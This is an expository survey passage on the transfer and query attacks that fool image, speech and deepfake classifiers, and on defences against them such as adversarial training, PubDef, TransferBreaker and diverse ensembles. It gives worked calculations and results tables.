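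The experiments used 5,000 ImageNet pictures that four standard networks had all classified correctly, and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Most surrogates were standard ResNets. The table gives error rates for seven of the defences. The CDA attack trains a generator to produce the perturbations, and the RFA attack crafts them against an adversarially trained surrogate.

| Defence | No attack | PGD | CDA | RFA |
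|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing colour depth | 10.9% | 100.0% | 97.6% | 81.7% |
| Random resizing and padding | 5.9% | 98.2% | 98.3% | 77.5% |
| NRP (purification) | 9.8% | 78.9% | 3.9% | 21.0% |
| DiffPure (purification) | 8.3% | 13.1% | 62.0% | 69.4% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 22.2% | 22.1% | 26.0% | 62.0% |
| ℓ∞ training with feature denoising | 18.6% | 18.6% | 22.6% | 53.4% |
| ℓ2 adversarial training | 56.8% | 61.2% | 73.2% | 87.3% |

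The first column gives the error with no attack, which is the baseline for the others. With ℓ∞ adversarial training, the network gets 22% of pictures wrong both under PGD and with no attack, so PGD achieved nothing. None of the 22 attacks other than RFA raised either ℓ∞-trained network's error by more than about 4 points, while RFA raised it by 35 to 40. RobustBlack shows the same pattern, but the effect here is much larger, at four times the budget.

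The defences that failed were those that process the image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. For the simple ones, such as reducing the colour depth, the test was close to a white-box attack. Zhao and colleagues put a ResNet behind every defence, and PGD on the ResNet-50 surrogate succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 44% to 80% on undefended networks of other designs. Presumably the surrogate and the protected classifier were the same network, or nearly so, and the processing did not stop the attack.

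The purifier DiffPure adds random noise to the picture and then removes it, along with any perturbation, using many steps of a diffusion model. Its designers had claimed strong white-box robustness. It resisted PGD well but not CDA or RFA, whose perturbations are smoother or follow the shapes in the picture. NRP, another purifier, showed almost the reverse pattern. It made fewer errors on CDA's pictures than on unaltered ones, but an attack that uses momentum raised its error rate to 93%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such defences are tailored to the kinds of perturbation their designers had in mind.

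Gradient masking could explain why earlier white-box tests missed the weakness, but not why the transferred attacks worked, since those attacks never used the defence's gradients. It does explain the missed weakness in random resizing, because Athalye and colleagues had already reduced that defence's accuracy to 0% by averaging gradients over the random choices. DiffPure has two of the features they warned about, randomness and a very long calculation.

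Wang, Zheng and colleagues provide better evidence on DiffPure, at the smaller budget of 4/255. They put various purifiers in front of one standard ResNet-50. Adversarial examples made with ordinary PGD on the bare classifier fooled the DiffPure version 6% of the time. An attack that averaged over random draws, but computed gradients as if the purifier left the picture unchanged, succeeded 16% of the time. They then computed true gradients through a simpler diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps and transferred the resulting examples to DiffPure, where they succeeded 64% of the time. The difference between 16% and 64%, at the same budget and against the same defence, means that the weaker attack missed many adversarial examples because its gradients were poor.

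So masking accounts for at least part of DiffPure's apparent robustness. The larger budget may account for some of the damage that Zhao and colleagues saw, because they ran no white-box attack at 16/255 for comparison. The attacker in the later test also had the exact classifier used with the purifier, which few outsiders would have. Wang, Zheng and colleagues reply that sharing the classifier isn't enough by itself, and they support this with a good control. When they used a simple blurring filter as the stand-in purifier, success on DiffPure was only 7%, so an attacker also needs a stand-in that behaves like the real purifier.

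### The price in clean accuracy

Adversarial training protects against both kinds of attacker, but it reduces accuracy on unattacked images and takes a lot of computing time. Zhao and colleagues' two ℓ∞-trained networks misclassified 19% and 22% of the unattacked images that four standard networks all classified correctly. Yan and colleagues needed about 52 hours to train one larger CIFAR-10 network.

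Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because it steers the network away from patterns that are useful but that an attacker can change. For example, a data set might contain two patterns. The first gives the right class for 95% of pictures, but a change within the attack budget can always reverse it. The second is right for only 80%, but no permitted change affects it. A network that uses the first pattern scores 95% on clean pictures and 0% against a perfect white-box attacker. Adversarial training pushes the network towards the second pattern, which gives 80% on both clean and attacked pictures.

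Now suppose that attackers can only use transfer attacks, and that their changes reverse the first pattern in a share t of pictures. The first network scores 95% × (1 − t), which is higher than the robust network's 80% as long as t is below about 16%. In that case, using the robust network sacrifices 15 points of accuracy on unchanged pictures to stop attacks that these attackers can't carry out.

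Undefended networks are nowhere near this threshold. LGV fooled a standard ResNet-50 90% of the time, so doing without a defence isn't an option. But the defender may be able to buy less of it. Yan and colleagues also trained a WideResNet-34-10 with Muon on ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 applied to every value has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, so this is considerably milder training. Here it is beside the network trained on ℓ∞ attacks, with both tested on ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255:

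| Trained on | No attack | White-box attack | Transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attacks, 8/255 | 83.2% | 46.7% | 79.7% |
| ℓ2 attacks, 0.5 | 90.0% | 26.9% | 86.7% |

The milder network is 20 points less accurate than the ℓ∞-trained network against the white-box attacker, but 7 points more accurate both against the transferred attack and on unattacked inputs. If all errors are equally bad, the ℓ∞-trained network is the better choice only when white-box attacks make up more than about a quarter of the inputs. Someone who keeps the parameters secret and expects few attacks would therefore lose accuracy by choosing the ℓ∞-trained network, even though it has the better leaderboard score.

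That calculation depends on the weak surrogate in Yan and colleagues' transfer test. They didn't attack the milder network from an adversarially trained surrogate, and the advantage could shrink or vanish if someone did. It also depends on the network's parameters staying secret. A company that deploys a public checkpoint, or fine-tunes one lightly, should expect attackers to have nearly the same parameters.

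Combining an adversarially trained network with a standard one to recover clean accuracy can weaken protection against black-box attacks. One of the nine models in RobustBlack is built this way. It ranked second on the ImageNet leaderboard, and AutoAttack fooled it less often than any of the other eight. But seven of the black-box attacks fooled it more often than they fooled networks with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues think the standard network causes this weakness, since attacks built on standard surrogates are good at fooling standard networks. The leaderboard couldn't have revealed it because AutoAttack contains no transfer attack.

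Other defences target transferred attacks directly. *Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation* (2025) reports a defence that resisted transferred examples better than three forms of adversarial training and had higher clean accuracy. DiffPure resisted transferred examples slightly better than this defence, but it lost more clean accuracy and took far more computation.

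## Can a model be trained to resist transferred attacks alone?

A defender who keeps the model's parameters secret may not need protection against every perturbation within the budget. If attackers can only transfer perturbations from surrogate models, the defender could train on the ones they are likely to send and ignore the rest. This works well as long as attackers use the kinds of surrogate the defender anticipated.

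### Training on other networks' attacks

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* introduced this approach as a cure for the degenerate minimum, in which a network trained on its own single-step attacks learns a misleading gradient. The method, which has the same name as the paper, works as follows:

1. The trainer collects a few networks that have already finished training and freezes their parameters.
2. For each batch of pictures, the trainer picks either the network in training or one of the frozen networks.
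3. The trainer makes single-step adversarial examples on the chosen network and puts them in place of half the batch.
4. The trainer updates the new network on the mixed batch, using the correct labels.

The new network can lower its loss on attacks made on a frozen network only by classifying them correctly. Distorting its own gradient doesn't help against these attacks.

Despite the name, the result isn't an ensemble. The defender deploys just one network, and the others only supply training examples.

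Tramèr and colleagues trained several versions of Inception v3 and tested them on 10,000 ImageNet pictures with a perturbation budget of 16/256. They created 20 transferred attacks by applying five attack methods to three networks not used in training, first to each network separately and then to all three together. The table gives error rates, and the last column shows the rate for the worst of the 20 attacks.

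| Source of training attacks | No attack | Own single-step attack | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| The network itself | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Itself and two frozen networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Itself and three frozen networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

Compared with standard single-step training, training with three frozen networks raises the error under attacks computed on the network itself by 17 points and lowers the error under the worst transferred attack by 7 points. The defender gives up little white-box robustness for this gain. The standard network's white-box error was only 26.6% largely because of gradient masking, and Tramèr and colleagues report that stronger white-box attacks break both kinds of network about equally often.

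Using three frozen networks instead of two barely changed the error under transferred attacks. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the method helps mainly because the network being trained can't influence some of its training attacks, and that the variety of those attacks matters much less.

They also adapt a theorem from research on models trained on one source of data and used on another. It bounds a network's error under a future black-box attack if the network resists the attacks it was trained on and the future attack is not "much stronger" on average than those attacks.

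Later attacks were much stronger. The best network trained this way, an Inception ResNet v2, had 73.0% accuracy under the worst of the 20 earlier attacks. The most effective of those 20 were single-step attacks, because the many-step attacks of the time transferred poorly. Other researchers then improved many-step attacks with momentum, random changes to the picture, and better use of the shortcut connections in ResNet surrogates. By April 2020, the strongest of these attacks had cut the same network's accuracy to 22%, at almost the same budget.

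A 2017 competition had already shown that a defence's accuracy can vary widely between attacks. The winning defence, which removed noise from images, averaged 95.3% accuracy over all the submitted attacks but fell to 11.8% on some of them. The defence with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, randomly altered each image before passing it to Tramèr and colleagues' network.

### A game against public models

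In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) assume an attacker who can download any public model for the task and run any known attack on it, but can't train or fine-tune a model or use queries to refine an attack. The attacker also doesn't know the target's parameters or training data. They argue that this kind of attack takes the fewest resources to carry out, and that an operator can deal with query attacks by other means, such as limiting how many queries each user may send.

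An attacker under these limits has a finite number of options, each pairing a public model with an attack method. Sitawarin and colleagues treat this as a game in which the attacker picks a pair, the defender picks a model, and the defender's score is the resulting accuracy.

In the simplest version, the defender trains a separate model against each pair of public model and attack method, then chooses among the trained models at random. Suppose there are two possible attacks. Model 1 gets 90% of pictures right under attack 1 and 40% under attack 2, and model 2 does the reverse. If the defender always uses model 1, the attacker will choose attack 2 and the defender will score 40%. Choosing between the models with equal probability gives an average of 65% under either attack. With four public models and PGD as the only attack method, the best random strategy scored 73.0%.

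A single model trained on all four attacks did much better, with over 90% accuracy under each. Its training minimises

𝔼[ L(f(x), y) + Σ πᵢ L(f(xᵢ′), y) ],

where xᵢ′ is the picture altered by attack i, and πᵢ is the weight the defender gives to that attack. Unlike the min-max formula for ordinary adversarial training, this one doesn't require a new search for the worst perturbation after every update. The altered pictures depend only on the public models, so the defender can make them once, in advance.

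PubDef, the resulting defence, trains on very few of the available attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues sort public models into four groups by how they were trained: normally, on ℓ∞ attacks, on ℓ2 attacks, or to cope with corruptions such as blur and noise. For CIFAR-10, they train on PGD attacks from one model in each group. They test the defence against 264 attacks, which combine 24 public models with 11 attack methods, and report its accuracy under the most damaging one.

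| CIFAR-10 network | No attack | Worst of 264 transferred attacks | Square Attack, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 85.3% | 68.8% | 67.3% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 8.8% |

PubDef is 20 points more accurate than the adversarially trained network under transferred attack and 11 points more accurate on unaltered images. But a white-box PGD attack with enough steps reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0%, below that of the adversarially trained network. The risk inequality allows the ranking of two models to depend on the attacker, as it does for these two.

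On ImageNet, PubDef scored 78.6% on unaltered images and 63.0% under the worst transferred attack, compared with 63.0% and 36.2% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The comparison is less fair than the one on CIFAR-10 because the adversarially trained network appears to be one of the 24 public models available to the attacker. If so, the attack on it was a white-box attack. Its 36.2% is close to the 35.0% that RobustBlack lists for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 under AutoAttack. The same problem seems to affect the CIFAR-100 comparison, where PubDef scored 50.8% and the baseline 32.8%. A company that trained its own robust network and kept it private would probably do better than these baselines.

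Against query attacks, Sitawarin and colleagues add an existing defence that puts random noise on each input. With it, PubDef keeps 79.8% accuracy after 1,000 queries but loses about 7 points of clean accuracy. The same noise raises the undefended network's accuracy under attack from 0.2% to 66.2%, which suggests that it mostly disrupts the attack's random search, as random choice among members did in Boytsov and colleagues' ensembles. An attacker with enough queries to repeat each one and average the answers might overcome this defence.

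### How far does PubDef's protection extend?

PubDef trained on only four of the 264 attacks, but its accuracy was 1.7 points lower on the full set than on those four. On ImageNet the difference was 7.6 points. Training on all 24 public models instead of four raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack by only about 1 point.

But every surrogate in the test belonged to a group that was represented in the training. Sitawarin and colleagues also trained versions of PubDef with one group left out:

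| Group left out of training | Accuracy under the worst transferred attack |
|---|---|
| None | 88.6% |
| Normal | 83.4% |
| ℓ∞-trained | 80.6% |
| ℓ2-trained | 60.1% |
| Corruption-trained | 56.9% |

The most damaging attack always came from the group that was left out. Without the ℓ2-trained or the corruption-trained model, PubDef scores below the adversarially trained network's 68.8%. A defender therefore has to anticipate how the attacker's surrogate was trained, and a new training method could create a group nobody has prepared for.

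Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that PubDef resists so many unseen attacks because transferred perturbations occupy a small part of the space of possible perturbations. Perturbations made on different ℓ2-trained models had an average cosine similarity of 0.24, which is high for vectors with 3,072 coordinates. The average was only 0.04 for normally trained models, so similar directions can't fully explain why training on attacks from one of those models protects against attacks from the others.

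Attacks on four surrogates at once, one from each group, were no stronger than the best single-surrogate attack, and PubDef kept 91.7% accuracy under them. Sitawarin and colleagues averaged the surrogates' scores in these attacks and left more sophisticated ensemble attacks to later work. They acknowledge that a well-funded attacker could train a private surrogate, for instance by having the target label the training data, and might bypass the defence.

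### A surrogate trained with the same defence

*TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker who trains a private surrogate. It studies speech recognition, where companies often fine-tune a public model such as OpenAI's Whisper on their own recordings and keep the result private. An attacker can still download the public model and use it as a surrogate.

Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words per 100 words spoken, and added words can push it above 100. Across three languages and four models, ordinary fine-tuned systems averaged a word error rate of 16.4 on clean recordings and 92.6 on recordings altered to fool the public model. Fine-tuning on more data hardly helped. In a separate experiment with two Polish systems, increasing the fine-tuning data from 30 to 1,000 hours of speech lowered the error rate under attack by only 4 or 5 points,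 to about 82.

Standard adversarial fine-tuning, which generates attacks on the private model as it trains, reduced the average error under attack from 92.6 to 42.8. TransferBreaker, which also uses attacks generated on the frozen public model, reduced it to 27.8. TransferBreaker also had a slightly lower error on clean recordings, 18.9 compared with 20.3.

Nafez and colleagues use a linear approximation to explain the advantage of attacks on the public model. Let ∇L be the private model's gradient and u the direction of an attack made on the public model, with length 1. For a small ℓ2 budget ε, the two kinds of training try to minimise, on average:

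- **Attacks on the private model:** L + ε‖∇L‖
- **Attacks on the public model:** L + ε(∇L · u)

Training the private model on its own attacks has to shrink its whole gradient, whereas training it on the public model's attacks only has to shrink the part along u, which leaves the model freer to fit the speech data.

Suppose the gradient has length 1 and a cosine of 0.6 with u. If training removes the part along u, the transferred attack no longer raises the loss. But the rest of the gradient has length √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, so a white-box attacker can still raise the loss 80% as much as before. PubDef is an extreme case of the same pattern, with high accuracy under transferred attacks and zero accuracy under white-box attack.

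The remaining 0.8 is also a weakness for an attacker with a better surrogate to find. Nafez and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence, but not the private model or its training data. The attacker fine-tuned the public model on a different set of recordings with the same defence, then attacked the result. Averaging Nafez and colleagues' figures over Polish and Portuguese and three of the models gives these word error rates:

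| Attacks used in training | Clean | Attack from public model | Attack from defence-aware surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the public model | 15.2 | 23.0 | 56.7 |
| On the public model and on the private model | 16.5 | 28.9 | 45.2 |
| Full TransferBreaker | 15.8 | 24.0 | 43.1 |

Training only on the public model's attacks gives the lowest error when the attacker uses the public model, but the error more than doubles when the attacker trains a surrogate with the same defence. That higher error ranged from 48.6 to 62.8 across the individual tests, compared with 37.2 to 48.9 for the full method.

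The full method adds attacks that at first mostly follow the public model's gradient, then gradually give more weight to the private model's. It also penalises the private model if its internal representation of an altered recording moves too far from the public model's representation of the clean one. Most of the improvement against the defence-aware surrogate seems to come from including some attacks on the private model, since adding standard adversarial training to the public model's attacks does nearly as well. The defender also needs some general robustness once the attacker can build a close copy.

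### When the pictures change

A defence can also fail on unfamiliar inputs, even when the attacker uses familiar surrogates. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) studied five detectors that classify pictures of faces as real or fake. They trained all five on the FaceForensics++ data set and attacked them with FGSM, PGD and FPBA, which was designed for deepfake detectors and also alters a picture's frequency patterns. The ℓ∞ budget was 9/255.

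They trained new versions of each detector on 80% clean pictures and 20% adversarial examples made in various ways. The table gives the average success rate of the three attacks when the surrogate and target are different detectors. Both columns use surrogates trained on FaceForensics++, but the pictures in the last column come from another data set, Celeb-DF-V2.

| Adversarial examples in training | FaceForensics++ pictures | Celeb-DF-V2 pictures |
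|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 55.8% |
| FGSM, same design as the target | 37.1% | 66.0% |
| PGD, same design as the target | 34.2% | 59.9% |
| PGD, several designs | 14.4% | 54.1% |
| All three attacks, all five designs | 6.2% | 57.0% |

On images from the training data set, more variety in the training attacks gave much better protection. The 6.2% result overstates that protection, though, because the test used the same five designs and three attacks as the training. It doesn't show how well the model would resist attacks made with an unfamiliar surrogate.

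On Celeb-DF-V2, the most varied training gave no protection, and training with FGSM made attacks more successful. The attack methods and surrogate designs stayed the same, so changing the images was enough to remove the benefit. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the detectors had overfitted to how the perturbations look on their training images.

The Celeb-DF-V2 figures are hard to interpret exactly because the success rate seems to count every misclassified picture, and detectors trained on FaceForensics++ make more mistakes on these pictures even without an attack. With only two classes, random guessing would also be wrong half the time. Still, if the training had protected the detectors on new pictures as it did on familiar ones, the success rate should have fallen clearly, but it did not.

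Leaving one attack out of training gave a similar result. A detector trained on FGSM and FPBA reduced the success of transferred PGD from 89.8% to 39.5% on FaceForensics++, so the protection partly extended to an attack the detector hadn't seen. On Celeb-DF-V2, the same training raised PGD's success from 66.7% to 72.9%. Success also rose on that dataset when FGSM or FPBA was left out instead.

### Transfer and query attacks pull in different directions

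The same PubDef network scores 88.6% under transferred attacks and 8.8% under a query attack, though both are black-box attacks. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) found that changing the learning rate, an ordinary training setting that controls how far each step moves the parameters, can improve robustness to one of these kinds of attack while reducing robustness to the other.

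The ResNet-18 networks were trained on CIFAR-10 without any adversarial examples and differed only in learning rate. The transferred attack used ten surrogates of various designs and a method that looks for flat regions of high loss. The query attack was the Square Attack with 500 queries, and both attacks had a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Learning rate | No attack | Transferred attack | Query attack |
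|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.1 (the usual value) | 95% | 0% | 26% |

Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 raises accuracy under the transferred attack from 0% to 48% but halves accuracy under the query attack. Lower clean accuracy explains only part of that drop, since accuracy under the query attack also falls as a share of clean accuracy, from 27% to 16%. On ImageNet, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 likewise raises accuracy under the transferred attack from 11% to 20% and lowers it under the query attack from 34% to 12%, though clean accuracy also falls from 69% to 47%.

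Zimmer and Karame explain the pattern by how sharply the loss curves as the input changes. A high learning rate tends to produce a smoother loss. Suppose the loss has to rise by c before the network makes a mistake, the gradient has length g, and the greatest curvature is σ. The smallest change that causes a mistake then has an ℓ2 length of at least roughly

c/g − 2σc²/g³.

With c = 1 and g = 2, this is 0.5 if the loss is straight and 0.25 if σ = 1. A curved loss therefore lets smaller changes succeed, so a query attacker can more easily find one within the budget.

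Higher curvature makes transferred attacks less effective because it makes the target less like its surrogates. Zimmer and Karame compared the gradients of networks trained at different learning rates with those of a surrogate trained at 0.1. The median cosine similarity was around 0.25 for the higher learning rates and approached zero for the lowest ones. A low learning rate can therefore leave the target with more weaknesses, but in directions that attackers don't find using these surrogates.

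This protection may work only if the attacker doesn't know about it. All ten surrogates used the usual training settings, including a learning rate of 0.1. An attacker who trained some surrogates at 0.0001 might find gradients closer to the target's, as the defence-aware attacker did in speech recognition.

A defender can find a compromise by adjusting several settings together. Zimmer and Karame searched 100 combinations of learning rate, batch size and two other settings. The best combination for a single network scored 87% on clean pictures, 51% under the transferred attack and 30% under the query attack. Adversarial training took much more computation but scored 86%, 69% and 68%, so the two kinds of black-box robustness don't have to conflict.

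## Why should a diverse ensemble resist transferred attacks?

Training a single network against expected attacks requires the defender to guess which surrogate models the attacker will use. A diverse ensemble is supposed to avoid the need for this guess. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) gives the usual argument. An altered image has to fool several members at once to change the ensemble's answer. If the members' weaknesses lie in different directions, few small changes can do that, and an attack built on another model is unlikely to find one.

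### How much does a vote help?

Take five members and an attack that fools each of them 30% of the time, independently. A majority vote fails when the attack fools at least three:

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.163.

The vote fails 16% of the time, about half as often as a single member. It fails 8% of the time with eleven members and less than 2% of the time with 25.

However, if an attack fools each member more than half the time, voting can make the ensemble more vulnerable than a single member. If the attack fools each member independently 60% of the time, it fools a majority of five members 68% of the time and a majority of eleven 75% of the time. Transferred attacks often fool undefended networks more than half the time.

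The calculation also depends heavily on members failing independently. Suppose 20% of attacks fool every member, and the other 80% fool each member independently with probability 12.5%. Each member still fails 30% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125), but the majority fails on all of the shared 20% and on 1.6% of the rest, or about 21% of all attacks. Adding members can't reduce this below 20%.

Members can also fail together because some pictures are easier to attack. Suppose half the pictures lie close to every member's decision boundary, and the attack fools each of five members independently on 60% of them and never works on the other half. The majority vote then fails on 68% of the easy half, or 34% of all pictures, which is worse than the 30% for a single member.

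| How the attack fools five members | Each member fails | Majority fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, at 30% on every picture | 30% | 16% |
| 20% of attacks fool all, the rest fool each at 12.5% | 30% | 21% |
| Always the same pictures for every member | 30% | 30% |
| At 60% on half the pictures, never on the others | 30% | 34% |

Someone who measured only how often the attack fools each member would see no difference between these four ensembles.

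(The table assumes that all the members an attack fools give the same wrong answer. With ten classes they may not. If two members say "cat" and the other three say "dog", "frog" and "ship", "cat" still gets the most votes.)

In *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, Adam and Speciel (2020) measure joint failure directly. They take the rate at which an attack gets the same wrong answer from every member and divide it by the product of the members' individual failure rates. If adversarial examples were scattered at random, the ratio would be about 1. In the second row of the table, it would be 0.2/0.3⁵, or about 82. The ratio describes only the attack the tester ran, so a low value doesn't rule out a better attack that fools all the members.

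A proof could rule out an attack that fools several members of an ensemble at once. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) extends methods for proving a single network robust so that they cover several networks jointly, but the methods worked only on tiny models. The paper warns that without such a proof, or some effort to make the members' weaknesses differ, an ensemble's apparent effectiveness may be misleading.

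A defender can also use diversity without a vote, by keeping spare models and switching when an attack appears. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies this approach for sets of models with nearly equal accuracy. Switching can work as long as at least one model withstands the attack. If five models each fail on 30% of attacks independently, all five fail on only 0.24%, but if 20% of attacks fool every model, switching can't help with those. The defender also has to notice the attack and know which model withstands it. Diversity can also reduce privacy. On a data set about criminal reoffending, more diverse collections of decision trees held up better under attack, but someone who could see the trees could also reconstruct the training data more accurately.

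### What does averaging do to the gradient?

Many ensembles average their members' scores instead of counting votes. Linear models show what this does to an attacker who has all the parameters. Let K members have weight vectors w₁, …, w_K of length 1, and let every pair have cosine ρ. The gradient of the average score is the average of the weight vectors, w̄. The earlier calculation for several surrogates gives its squared length, after dividing by K²:

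‖w̄‖² = (K + K(K − 1)ρ)/K² = (1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K.

The averaged gradient w̄ therefore has length ‖w̄‖ = √((1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K). If every member gives a picture the same margin, the average has that margin too, and the attacker needs 1/‖w̄‖ times the ℓ2 budget that would fool a single member.

| Cosine between members (ρ) | 4 members | 16 members | Limit for many members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 times | 4.0 times | none |
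| 0.1 | 1.8 times | 2.5 times | 3.2 times |
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 1.7 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.6 | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |

An ensemble of four members with orthogonal gradients doubles the budget a white-box attacker needs. With a margin of 0.5, the attack succeeds at a budget of 1 instead of 0.5. If the gradients instead have a pairwise cosine of ρ > 0, the gain levels off at 1/√ρ as members are added. This limit matters even for networks like those of Liu and colleagues, whose gradients were almost perpendicular, because a cosine of only 0.09 limits the gain to 3.3 times. Their transferred perturbations were more than eleven times larger than the surrogate alone required.

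Equal weights can make an ensemble less robust than its best member if one member is much more fragile than the others. Suppose two members give the same margin and have orthogonal gradients of lengths 3 and 1. Their plain average has a gradient of length 1.58, so the more robust member would do better alone. Giving the fragile member a weight of 0.1 reduces the length to 0.95. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) makes this point for bounds on real networks and proposes RobBoost, which chooses the weights to improve provable robustness.

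Kariyappa and Qureshi add a penalty during training that grows with the cosines between members' loss gradients, and they regard −1 as ideal for two members. But in the linear case, two members with opposite weights have a cosine of −1 and cancel completely, so their average gives every picture the same score and can't classify anything.

The lowest cosine that all pairs of gradients in an ensemble of K models can share is −1/(K − 1), which is −0.25 for five models and close to zero for fifty. Adam and Speciel point out that a large ensemble trained towards this minimum ends up with nearly orthogonal gradients, which they expect independently trained models to have without any penalty.

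Another proposed measure is the share of all directions that lower every member's score for the correct class. If the K members' gradients are orthogonal, this share is 1/2ᴷ, or about 3% for five members. An attacker needs only one such direction and doesn't pick directions at random, so a small share doesn't guarantee robustness.

A low share also doesn't mean that an ensemble is good. Adam and Speciel give the example of ten members that each always predict a different one of the ten classes. One member is always right, so no attack can fool them all, but the ensemble is useless. Three copies of one adversarially trained network have the worst possible share, 50%, but might still be more robust than three diverse networks with ordinary training.

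### Transfer among members and transfer onto the ensemble

The cosine ρ determines how well an attack on one member works on another. The success of an outside attack depends instead on the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the members' gradients. Suppose this cosine is b for every member. A step of length ε against the surrogate's gradient then lowers each member's score, and therefore the average, by εb. For a given b, this drop doesn't depend on the number of members or their cosines with each other.

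Diversity affects the outside attacker only by limiting b, the surrogate's cosine with each member. No direction can have a cosine with every member greater than the length of the averaged gradient, which is 0.5 for four members with orthogonal gradients. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.3 with each member is well within that limit, and its attack does as much damage to the ensemble as to one member.

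Whether diversity training lowers b depends on how the members become different. In the earlier example, every model's gradient has a common part and a private part, and any two gradients have a cosine of 0.3. The designer of a four-member ensemble could make the members rely less on the common part, which would reduce transfer both among the members and from outside models.

The designer could also keep the common part unchanged and make the private parts point away from each other. The cosines between four private parts can all be as low as −1/3, which lowers the cosine between members to 0.3 − 0.7/3 ≈ 0.07. Attacks would then hardly transfer among members. But each member would still have a cosine of 0.3 with every outside surrogate, so transfer from surrogates to the ensemble would not change.

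Here is what each attacker needs, for a margin of 0.5:

| Target | White-box budget | Transfer budget with very many surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Four members with opposed private parts | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Averaging the members' gradients cancels their private parts and leaves only the common part, with length √0.3 ≈ 0.55. The shorter gradient makes white-box attacks harder. But averaging many outside surrogates also leaves the common part, so a transfer attacker with enough surrogates finds the ensemble's exact gradient. In this example, diversity does nothing against transferred attacks and removes the advantage of keeping the parameters secret.

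An ensemble can also have a high transfer rate among its members but a low transfer rate from outside surrogates. If the ensemble is five copies of one unusual private model, any attack that fools one copy fools them all, yet attacks from ordinary surrogates may rarely fool the ensemble.

The transfer rate among members is a fair guide to transfer from outside surrogates when those surrogates are about as similar to the members as the members are to each other. This is plausible if everyone trains ordinary networks separately on the same data, because any member could then have been the attacker's surrogate. Diversity training breaks this symmetry because it pushes the members away from each other but not necessarily from anyone else's model. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024) accept in *LOTOS* that low transfer among members doesn't necessarily mean a more robust ensemble,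 so they also attack their ensembles from independently trained surrogates.

### Why orthogonal gradients are not enough

A network's gradient changes from point to point, unlike a linear model's, so two networks can have orthogonal gradients and still share nearly all their adversarial examples.

Two models can have perpendicular gradients and still be fooled by the same small perturbation. Suppose their decision boundaries both run from left to right as fine sawteeth, and wherever one slopes up at 45°, the other slopes down at 45°. The two gradients are then perpendicular at each point. But both boundaries follow the same horizontal line to within the height of a tooth, so one short upward step crosses both.

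*TRS* (2021) turns this into a theorem. (The name stands for "transferability reduced smooth".) Let F be the surrogate and G the target. The paper counts an attack as transferring if both models classify the original picture correctly and both get the altered one wrong. The probability of this is at most

(ξ_F + ξ_G) / ( ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε² ),

provided the denominator is positive. The symbols are as follows:

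- ξ_F and ξ_G are the two models' average losses on unaltered pictures.
- ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either model gives to a wrong class on any ordinary picture.
- ε is the ℓ2 budget.
- B is the greatest length that either model's loss gradient can have.
- S is the largest cosine between the two loss gradients at any input.
- β limits how much either gradient can change per unit of distance. A smaller β means a smoother model.

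The square root comes from the angle between two gradients. If that angle is θ, a step halfway between the gradients makes an angle of θ/2 with each, and no other direction does better against both. The cosine of θ/2 is √((1 + cos θ)/2). For orthogonal gradients this is 0.71, so the halfway step is still quite effective against both models.

Some made-up numbers show how much each term matters. Let each model have an average loss of 0.05, with ℓ_min = 2, B = 1 and ε = 0.5. The theorem then gives these upper limits on transfer:

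| Smoothness | Identical gradients (S = 1) | Orthogonal gradients (S = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 13% | 11% |
| β = 3 | 40% | 25% |
| β = 5 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

Making the gradients orthogonal helps less than making the models smoother. Going from parallel gradients (S = 1) to orthogonal ones (S = 0) only reduces the factor 1 + √((1 + S)/2) from 2 to 1.71. The bound can be low even for two identical models if their gradients are small and smooth enough that few attacks succeed on either.

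The theorem is of little use as a guarantee for a real network, but it is more useful as a guide to what to train for. If a network confidently mislabels even one ordinary picture, the loss for that wrong class is almost zero. ℓ_min is then close to zero too, which makes the denominator negative for any reasonable budget.

*TRS* also proves a lower bound on transfer of roughly the form C − k√(1 − S′), where S′ is the smallest cosine between the gradients at any input. If the gradients point in nearly the same direction at every input, attacks that work on the surrogate must transfer fairly often. Smoother models have a larger C and a smaller k, so smoothness raises this bound too. A defender who makes the members smooth without making their gradients differ could therefore increase the minimum amount of transfer.

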